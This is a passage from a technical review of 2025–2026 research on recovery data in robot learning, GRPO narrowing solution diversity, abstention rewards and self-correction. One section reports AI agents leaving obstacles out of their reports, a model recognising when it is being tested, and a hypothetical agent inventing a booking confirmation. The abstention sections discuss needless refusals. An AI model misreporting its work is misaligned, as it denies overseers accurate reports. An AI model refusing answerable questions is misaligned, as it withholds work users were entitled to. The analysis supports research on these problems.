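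The comparison on the same robot is more reliable, and it shows at least a twofold saving over full demonstrations. The only real task it covers is shirt-hanging, because collecting enough full demonstrations for the others would have required too many resources. RaC also consistently outperformed training on corrections alone. In the simulated task, ending each run after the intervention improved results even without the first rule.

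The trials began from varied but ordinary positions with no deliberate faults, so the gains were in clean performance. RaC's successful runs in simulation were typically longer than those of the other methods because they included retries. Policies from later training rounds recovered more often and succeeded more often, but they had also trained on more data, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the recoveries.

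### Effects on clean performance in 2026 studies

Three studies from 2026 allow closer comparisons because each includes policies that differ mainly in whether or how they used recoveries in training.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on four tabletop tasks, partly from recordings of people using their own hands to recover from failures. Zhang used an AI agent as the teacher in two simulated studies. The agent took over after a policy made a mistake, demonstrated a repair, and then let the policy try to continue. If the policy failed, the agent extended its demonstration from where it had ended. At least in the main study, the length of each demonstration therefore depended on what the policy could already do. The earlier study tested a simpler version.

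*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 2-billion-parameter model for planning rather than movement. The model looks at a scene and chooses whether to pick up an object, place it, move the arm out of view or stop. Some training runs began after a deliberate error, such as an object in the wrong container.

| Study | What changed | Success from normal starts | Success from failure starts |
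|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 300 human recoveries in place of 300 human successes | 63.8% → 71.2% | 65.0% → 71.2% |
| Ge and colleagues | Same data, with a learned switch for recovery | 71.2% → 80.0% | 71.2% → 85.0% |
| Zhang, ten tasks | Recoveries added, same number of training steps | 78% → 88% | Not measured |
| Zhang, one task | Recoveries added, same number of training steps | 78.5% → 86.2% | Not measured |
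| Wang and colleagues | Error states added, same training budget | 15.5% → 20.3% | 11.6% → 22.2% |

Success from normal starts rose in every comparison. The figures for Wang and colleagues count only runs that finished the task without a wrong grasp or placement. Their normal starts include tasks already under way, and they don't report clean starts separately. The 15.5% and 20.3% are calculated from their overall scores and their scores on error states, which made up a third of the test.

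Some of these gains could be due to chance. The 7.4-point rise from replacing human successes with human recoveries is a difference of six runs out of 80. In Zhang's ten-task study, recovery training turned 18 failures into successes but also turned 8 successes into failures. If the training had no real effect, a net gain at least that large would occur about 4% of the time, and a net change at least that large in either direction 7.6% of the time. Zhang had also used the same test scenes to choose the starting policy. The average can rise even when a policy loses some abilities, which matters to a user who depends on one of the eight cases that became failures.

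Ge and colleagues found one design that did reduce clean performance. Their policy has a learned switch that estimates whether the robot needs to recover, and lets the recovery signal influence its movements only when it does. When they left the signal on all the time, the success rate fell from 80% to 70% when the robot started normally, and from 85% to 70% when it started from a failure. The policy could do well in both situations once it distinguished them, so the loss was avoidable.

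Without recovery data, reinforcement learning can weaken a model's ability to recover from errors. When Wang and colleagues trained only from normal starts, which did not reward recovery, the overall success rate rose from 19.0% to 25.0%, but the share of induced errors that the model corrected fell from 42.5% to 39.1%. Including error states in the training, with the same budget, raised the two figures to 34.1% and 65.5%.

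Even after the model corrected an error, the run was worse than one without an error. The model corrected 65.5% of induced errors but completed only 22.2% of those tasks without a further mistake. Simple calculations of recovery do not account for this difference.

### What recovery data cost

Recoveries take longer to record on a robot than clean successes, because someone must set up a failure, check it, repair it and reset the scene. Ge and colleagues measured 49 usable robot recoveries per operator hour, compared with 62 clean successes. People using their own hands produced about 517 recoveries per hour. At these rates, the 50 robot recoveries for each task took about an hour and the 300 human ones about 35 minutes.

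For about the same operator time, this mixture gave 85% success from failure starts, compared with 60% for 80 robot recoveries alone. The human recordings could not fully replace the robot recoveries. A policy trained on robot successes and human recoveries, with no robot recoveries, succeeded from only 8.8% of failure starts. Human recordings can show when and how far to back off, but the robot still has to learn how its own gripper makes contact.

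Automatic teachers replace operator time with computation. Zhang's ten-task study used 27 accepted recovery demonstrations, which made up about 1.5% of the actions in the training mix. But each attempt could take up to two hours, and the method needed a simulator that could restore the exact moment before a mistake. Wang and colleagues' supervised training took 12 hours on two large graphics processors. The reinforcement learning that followed took 48 hours on the same two processors, with four smaller ones running the simulator.

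Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) needed only one human demonstration in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*. Their software varies the demonstrated movement in a physics simulator, keeps successful runs that strayed from the original and returned, and then discards near-duplicates. On a task in which two arms flip a cardboard box, training on these runs instead of on copies of the demonstration adapted to new starting positions raised success from 38% to 93% in simulation and from 35% to 82% on a real robot.

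The tests varied the box's position, and in simulation also its weight and friction, so they don't separately measure performance under unchanged conditions. Larger datasets did not reliably improve the policy when near-duplicates were left in. The method explores only behaviour close to the original demonstration, so it can't discover a different way of doing the task.

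## Reinforcement learning on verified answers and the narrowing of solutions

Unlike behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on its own attempts, including its mistakes. It raises scores in mathematics and coding, but it can leave the model with fewer ways of solving a problem, and so fewer alternatives to try when an attempt fails.

### How one GRPO update works

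The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One update has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16, choosing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each right one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. "I don't know" also earns 0.
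3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change, and some versions add a KL penalty.

If three of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If only one is right, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success is weighted heavily. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in about two-thirds of groups. When it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, all eight are wrong in more than 99% of groups.

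The update can reinforce only answers that the model has just written. Because probabilities add up to one, making those answers more likely takes probability from everything else, including correct solutions that the model did not write this time. The next group then contains more of the favoured solutions, so the next update reinforces them further.

The objective rewards all correct solutions equally. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) point out in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* that, with a KL penalty, the ideal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. They attribute the imbalance that develops in training to small samples. In their simulation, two kinds of correct answer earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one kind became so rare within 1,000 updates that a group of sampled answers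 would contain fewer than one example of it on average. It recovered over the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs. Runs with larger groups generally drifted less, so this part of the narrowing is a trade-off against computing resources.

### Ten problems before and after training

Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 40% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

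| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| pass^3 (three attempts all succeed) | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| pass@2 (at least one of two succeeds) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| pass@10 (at least one of ten succeeds) | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The same change makes the model more consistent and removes the alternative solutions it would need for a second attempt. With just two attempts, the model without this training already performs better.

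This pattern can arise even if training works as intended. Suppose method A solves six of ten problems, method B solves the other four, and the model can't tell which method a problem needs. At first it picks a method at random and carries it out correctly 80% of the time, so it solves each problem 40% of the time. Method A earns more reward because it works on more problems, so the model shifts towards it. Once B has become rare, the groups of answers sampled for the other four problems are all wrong, and training no longer moves the model back towards B.

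If the model had kept choosing at random while improving its execution to 90%, pass@1 would be 0.45 and pass@10 above 0.99. Abandoning B therefore raises pass@1 by 9 points and lowers pass@10 by about 40 points. The trade-off is unavoidable only if nothing in a problem indicates which method it needs. A model that could tell the problems apart would solve each of the ten 90% of the time.

The best measure depends on the task. Pass@10 is useful when a program can check ten answers and keep a correct one, as in much of mathematics and coding. The booking agent can't make ten bookings and keep only a correct one, so its users care more about pass@1 and pass^3. But it still needs a second search strategy when its first one fails.

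### How large the loss is in practice

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared trained models, mostly between 7 and 32 billion parameters, with their base models. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses didn't seem to explain this, because on an easier test the base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest questions it solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find solutions it already had more often, without adding new ones.

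Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the model solved 19 instead of 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

Many published crossings are similarly weak. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one crossing passed the test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distort the results, because unfinished answers count as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens (word pieces) cut off 31% of one base model's answers but only 12% of its trained version's.

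Yang then used a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with a main training set.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

The losses are statistically reliable in the two smaller models but in neither of the larger ones. The training recipes also differed, so size may not explain the difference.

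In a more controlled comparison, Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and allowed up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 problems. GRPO with groups of eight raised pass@1 by 23 points. The GRPO model fell behind the base model after about 180 attempts and trailed it by 17 problems at 4,096, though that gap is within the margin of error. Training the model to imitate worked solutions raised pass@1 by only 12 points but left it 24 problems ahead of the base model at 4,096 attempts. For anyone who makes only a few attempts, GRPO's gain is far larger than its loss.

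### Unused openings and repeated wrong answers

The losses in Yang's two smaller models came from a few problems. Each trained model failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems that its base model had sometimes solved, and without those problems the overall loss disappeared. On these problems, the trained models had settled on a wrong answer, giving the same one in more than half of their attempts. Outcomes can differ widely even within one contest. The base model solved two problems from the same contest in 14 of 128 attempts each, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

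Yang's explanation is that training amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. This is the right answer if the model's wrong answers are scattered, but it can be a wrong one if they concentrate on a single tempting mistake.

A model can also stop producing correct solutions because it no longer starts them. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A computer can list every valid solution, so they could measure exactly what was lost. Between an early and a late stage of GRPO training, a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, but its pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%. The share of all valid solutions it found in 320 attempts also fell, from 47% to 27%.

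Zhou and Li then gave the model only the first number and operation of a particular kind of solution. Late in training, the model completed that kind 18.8% of the time with this hint and 10.4% without it. Early in training, it did so 13.1% of the time with the same hint. The model had become better at carrying out these solutions but less likely to begin them. Verma also found that most of the change occurred at points of choice. In a sample of mathematical reasoning, 99.8% of the shift in probabilities occurred in the half of the tokens about which the base model was least certain.

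Hints help less once a model has settled on a wrong answer. For nine of the problems that ProRL never solved, Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. No attempts succeeded with the first 128 tokens, and 17% succeeded with 4,096 tokens, which was nearly the whole solution. In one case, a trained model worked out the step it needed, expressed doubt about it, and returned to the usual wrong answer.

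### Training that preserves alternatives

Much of the narrowing happens after the useful learning has finished. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes over its problems. From the fifth pass to the last, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have avoided that loss and given up only 0.4 percentage points of pass@1.

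Later updates don't help because of the slope of pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. At p = 1/8 and k = 256, that factor is practically zero, so more training on a problem the model solves one time in eight can hardly improve pass@256. Chen and colleagues therefore shift updates towards problems with few or no successes. When every sampled answer in a group is wrong, their method makes those answers less likely, whereas GRPO would do nothing.

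Other remedies from 2026 store correct solutions and reuse them. Li and colleagues collect varied correct solutions from the base model before training, then replay the ones that have since become less likely. *DyJR* (2026) instead penalises the policy for drifting away from correct answers found in the last eight steps. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 34.1% with this method, compared with 29.8% with GRPO. Keeping older answers as well made the result worse.

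Models can also learn from differences among their wrong answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, found that models improved more on problems where their wrong answers varied. Their method increases the penalty for a common wrong answer and reduces it for a rare one, but never rewards a wrong answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, have a coding agent rank its own failed attempts by how much useful progress they made, so it can still learn when every attempt in a group fails.

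| Method | Model | Single-attempt accuracy | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on unsolved problems (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 77.5% → 75.6% | pass@256: 93.0% → 96.6% |
| Replay of base-model solutions (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.8% → 24.9% | pass@8: 45.4% → 46.9% |
| Lighter penalty for rare errors (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 54.1% | Higher at every k from 2 to 32 |
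| Ranking of failed attempts (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B | 32.1% → 34.7% | pass@3: 46.6% → 48.0% |

The first figure in each pair is for GRPO or a similar method without the remedy. Only the first remedy lowered single-attempt accuracy, and its model still scored 11 points above the base model. Some of the narrowing therefore happens because the ordinary reward gives no credit for alternatives. Narrowing also isn't universal at small k. In the replay result, plain GRPO's pass@8 was 45.4%, above the base model's 44.2%.

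### Can the training add new abilities?

The case against reinforcement learning as a way to teach models new methods rests on problems where every sampled answer is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes that the problems that most need a new method are the ones that give standard training no success to reinforce, and proposes a training curriculum to address this.

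*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build a new ability out of steps it already performs. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem in about 0.1% of attempts, and 256 attempts will usually all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in about 35% of attempts. Whether this is a new ability or an improvement in an old one is partly a matter of definition, but the user gets a solution that was previously out of practical reach.

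Chen and colleagues found problems that the trained model could solve but the base model failed in all 256 attempts. They found more problems that only the base model could solve, so the total did not show these gains.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* On 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, GRPO raised the number the agent could solve in 64 attempts from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Imitation on the same training questions lowered the number to 73, the opposite of its effect in Yang's mathematics runs. The difference between GRPO and imitation is harder to attribute to chance, since GRPO solved nine of the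 ten questions that only one of the two methods solved.

Evidence from longer training is also inconclusive. ProRL's developers trained it for an extended period on varied tasks and argued that this expanded its abilities, but it is one of the two models with a reliable loss in Yang's test. All these experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so results could differ for much larger training runs.

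### What the results show about recovery

Pass@k measures success across fresh attempts, whereas recovery requires a model to notice a mistake it has already made before it can make use of an alternative. A fall in pass@k suggests that recovery will be harder, but it doesn't measure recovery. *DyJR* describes a policy as "backtrackable" when it still gives recent successful alternatives some probability, which is a form of diversity. Wu and colleagues rank failures higher when they look recoverable, but their main results count only completed tasks.

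Models can also score higher without getting better at detecting errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested recovery more directly. They took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved, found a rare wrong answer to each, and cut it off at a point from which the model would still succeed about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these partial wrong answers. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests, where it started from the problem alone, rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%, because nearly every group of sampled answers was entirely correct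 and so gave no training signal.

When Kim and colleagues gave the models misleading early steps, the one trained on flawed beginnings lost less accuracy than the others. It also gained slightly less from correct early steps, because it was more likely to abandon sound reasoning, but its overall accuracy still rose.

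## Rewards for answering, abstaining and reporting failure

A model that has tried every approach it has and still can't solve a problem can say "I don't know." This is a form of graceful degradation, like an agent's report that a tool is down, but the usual reward for verified answers gives it zero, the same as a confident mistake.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even for a one-in-365 guess at someone's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers. It also holds for models with a search tool, because guessing still earns more on average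 than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

The same pressure appears in a GRPO update. If eight sampled answers to a hard question include one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three admissions of ignorance, the update reinforces the guess and discourages the wrong answers and the admissions equally.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, because developers use them to compare models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. They argue that separate tests for hallucination, meaning plausible but false statements, won't be enough while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

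### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give 0 for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t, so the model should abstain otherwise. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% confident can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70% confidence it can expect −0.2, so it should abstain. Ordinary scoring corresponds to t = 0.

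A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both models have a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40. The first answers everything and on average gets 66 right and 34 wrong. The second abstains on the 40 harder questions and on average gets 54 right and 6 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, the first model scores 66 and the second scores 54. If each wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the first scores −36 and the second scores 36.

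Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold, t, in the instructions. Otherwise, a model must apply the same level of caution to every test. An answer with 70% confidence is worth 0.4 points on average when t is 0.5 and −2 points when t is 0.9, so no single choice suits both tests. A model given the threshold can answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

The cautious model in the example still loses some accuracy, giving up 12 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones. If the model can't distinguish its right guesses from its wrong ones, no policy can keep the 12 and drop the 28. The trade-off would be smaller for a model with more knowledge. Abstaining on a question with no right answer loses no accuracy.

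### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether ordinary training on verified answers makes models worse at recognising such questions. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

OpenAI's o3-mini model created the unanswerable problems by rewriting answerable ones, for example by removing a necessary fact or adding a contradictory condition. In one original problem, consecutive integers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard and one is erased. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The altered version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

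Shi and colleagues measured refusals on these synthetic problems (SUM), on mathematics problems that people had identified as unanswerable (UMWP), and on unanswerable factual questions such as where all aliens are located (SelfAware). Ordinary training lowered refusal rates for every model on all three sets, in some cases by more than 80%. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%. Average refusal rates were already low before training, at roughly 0 to 20%.

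Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture. The last column is the unweighted average of the published scores on five tests of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
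| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Three of the models refused far more often after losing two to four points in average accuracy. Most losses on individual tests were between 0 and 5 points, and the largest was 10 points, on a contest with only 40 problems. The 10% mixture hardly changed the smallest model. At 30%, that model's average refusal rate reached about 90% and its accuracy stayed close to its peak, which suggests that ordinary training had never rewarded it for refusing.

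The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because all the answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have done equally well on SelfAware. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had rewritten, and about 13% did not meet their standard for a correct modification. If some of those were still solvable, training rewarded the models for refusing problems they should have answered.

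Larger shares of unanswerable problems in training can cause needless refusals even when every label is correct. Suppose a model can't tell whether a hard problem is answerable, and would solve it 20% of the time if it were. If 10% of training problems are unanswerable, answering earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and refusing earns 0.10. At 30%, answering earns 0.14 and refusing earns 0.30, so refusing is better. In the experiments, a 50% share lowered average accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, although those runs also had half as many answerable problems to learn from.

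### Paying for a useful refusal

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tried to limit needless refusals by penalizing them. On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. A small language model judges the explanation during training.

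The penalty means the model needs stronger evidence that a problem is unanswerable before it refuses. Suppose it has a 50% chance of solving a problem if the problem is answerable. It should refuse once the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 33% under Shi and colleagues' reward, or 60% under the Abstain-R1 reward. The Abstain-R1 threshold rises to 83% if the model can't identify what is missing. Both rewards still favour guessing when a problem is certainly answerable, so they teach models to spot unanswerable questions but not to say when they don't know the answer to a difficult one.

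Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on a set of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On their main test, its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its refusal rate on unanswerable ones rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. For 55.1% of the unanswerable questions, it also correctly explained what was missing, up from 0.6%. An explanation makes a refusal more useful because the user can supply the missing fact and ask again.

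The starting model in that comparison had not had the same training, which may be why abstention appears not to reduce accuracy. When Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable examples out of training, the model reached 67.5% accuracy and refused 4.4% of unanswerable questions. Learning to refuse therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points. The model with full training needlessly refused 20.4% of answerable questions, compared with 0.5% for the model trained without unanswerable examples. Refusing that many at random would have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, so its needless refusals were only slightly concentrated on questions it would have got wrong.

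Without the −1 penalty, the model needlessly refused 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy fell to 46.1%, while its refusals of unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%. With a penalty of −0.5, accuracy was 57.1% and the model refused 63.9% of unanswerable questions. The −1 penalty did slightly better on both measures, so the results at −0.5 were not the best that training could achieve.

Larger models in the same tests don't reliably refuse more. On a second benchmark, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered more questions correctly than the general model DeepSeek-V3 (83.4% against 77.5%) but refused far fewer unanswerable ones (9.1% against 31.2%). This fits the hallucination tax, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

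### Questions the model cannot answer reliably

Most questions have an answer that somebody knows, even if the model doesn't. For these cases, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount r for abstaining. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining when p exceeds (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth choice.

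| r | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so abstaining offered no advantage, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question. That is the best policy for a model that is right about half the time and can't identify any answers that are at least 65% likely to be correct. Qwen was better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. It was right on 82% of the questions it answered, up from about 71% before training. With only about 100 questions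 in the test set, differences of a few points mean little.

Abstention was harder to teach on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With r = −0.25, Granite's accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they taught the model to abstain but not when to do so. After reinforcement learning with r = −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 26% wrong and got only 35% right. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, its error rate was 8 points lower, but its accuracy was 31 points lower.

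*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) takes its confidence signal from the model's own samples. The model writes ten answers to a question and labels each "sure" or "unsure". A second model then groups the answers by meaning. Training rewards a "sure" label if the answer's group has at least five members, and an "unsure" label if it has fewer. After training, an "unsure" label counts as abstaining.

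A model could earn the confidence reward every time by writing wrong answers that disagree with one another and labelling them all "unsure". When An and Xu used this reward without a separate one for accuracy, the model abstained on almost everything, so they also rewarded correct answers. Agreement among samples can also mislead. Yang found that models trained on verified answers sometimes settle on one wrong answer, and the confidence reward would then favour labelling it "sure".

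An and Xu trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with the confidence reward on one set of factual questions, where its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. Its accuracy fell on three other sets, for example from 68.4% to 61.7% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 26.3% with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to imitate refusals on questions it previously got wrong. The confidence reward therefore prevented much of the over-abstention on unfamiliar questions.

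The next table shows accuracy and abstention for all four approaches. An and Xu measure abstention with an F1 score, which is high only if the model abstains on most of the questions it used to get wrong and on few others.

| Study and model | Comparison | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Same training without unanswerable problems | 52.8% → 50.0% | Unanswerable: 1% → 81% |
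| An and Xu, Llama3-8B | Starting model, TriviaQA | 68.4% → 61.7% | F1 score of 62 out of 100 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B, r = 0.3 | Starting model with an "I don't know" option | 65.4% → 48.0% | All questions: 7.3% → 41.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Same training without unanswerable problems | 67.5% → 57.2% | Unanswerable: 4.4% → 68.1% |

The tests and models differ too much to rank the results. Jha and colleagues' model lost the most accuracy, but all its questions were answerable, so any abstention could have replaced a correct answer. Shi and colleagues' model lost little accuracy, partly because careful reasoning can find some defects in mathematics problems.

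### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

An agent's report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. For example, if the agent worked around a missing file, that may be what the user most needs to know.

OpenAI announced two new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). It reported that in two tests, both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The accompanying safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a test named "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as their predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) is not reassured by the similar scores because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was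 being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use could be worse.

A reward based only on the finished work could be one cause of such omissions, because a full report and a selective one earn the same. The incentive to misreport is stronger if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose an agent that couldn't complete a booking invents a confirmation, and the checker accepts it with probability q. If an accepted booking earns 1 and an honest report of failure earns 0, the invention earns q on average. Deducting more than q/(1 − q) for each invention caught makes honesty the better choice. This is the same formula as for the confidence threshold, with the chance of fooling the checker in place of the chance of being right. If the checker misses 5% of inventions, a penalty of about 0.05 is enough, but if it misses 75%, the penalty has to exceed 3.

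Developers could also reward honest reports of failure. An agent would still have a reason to keep trying, because if it failed it could report that afterwards and get the same reward. But if training also penalises each tool call, the agent could stop too soon. Suppose success earns one point and a retry has a 10% chance of success. The retry adds 0.10 to the expected reward if an honest report of failure earns nothing, but only 0.05 if it earns half a point, so a smaller penalty would be enough to discourage it.

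OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. This suggests that the models can often identify and report the obstacles, and that reporting them doesn't inherently conflict with doing the work well. Liang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, into the prompt of the untrained 3-billion-parameter model. Its refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 48.8% to 50.4%. But instructions help only where someone includes them. To train a model to report obstacles without instructions, developers need a reward that compares its report with the obstacles that actually occurred. This is easiest when the developers have planted the obstacles themselves.

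## Training language models to correct their own reasoning

An agent can often repair its own mistakes, such as a wrong sum halfway through a calculation, though it can't restore a missing file. A language model generates each token from the text before it, so an uncorrected mistake becomes part of the input to every later step. Developers can show a model examples of repairs, reward it for successful corrections, or give it a command that discards a bad passage.

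### Learning the repair but not the mistake

Suppose a training example reads "Six tickets at €45 come to €280. Wait, 6 × 45 is 270, so the total is €270." Ordinary fine-tuning makes every token in it more likely, including the wrong total. To avoid this, developers can mask the loss on the mistake:

loss = − Σ mₜ × log P(token t | question and all earlier tokens)

The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in the mistake and 1 for tokens in the repair. The wrong total is still in the model's context, so the model learns to repair such mistakes without learning to make them.

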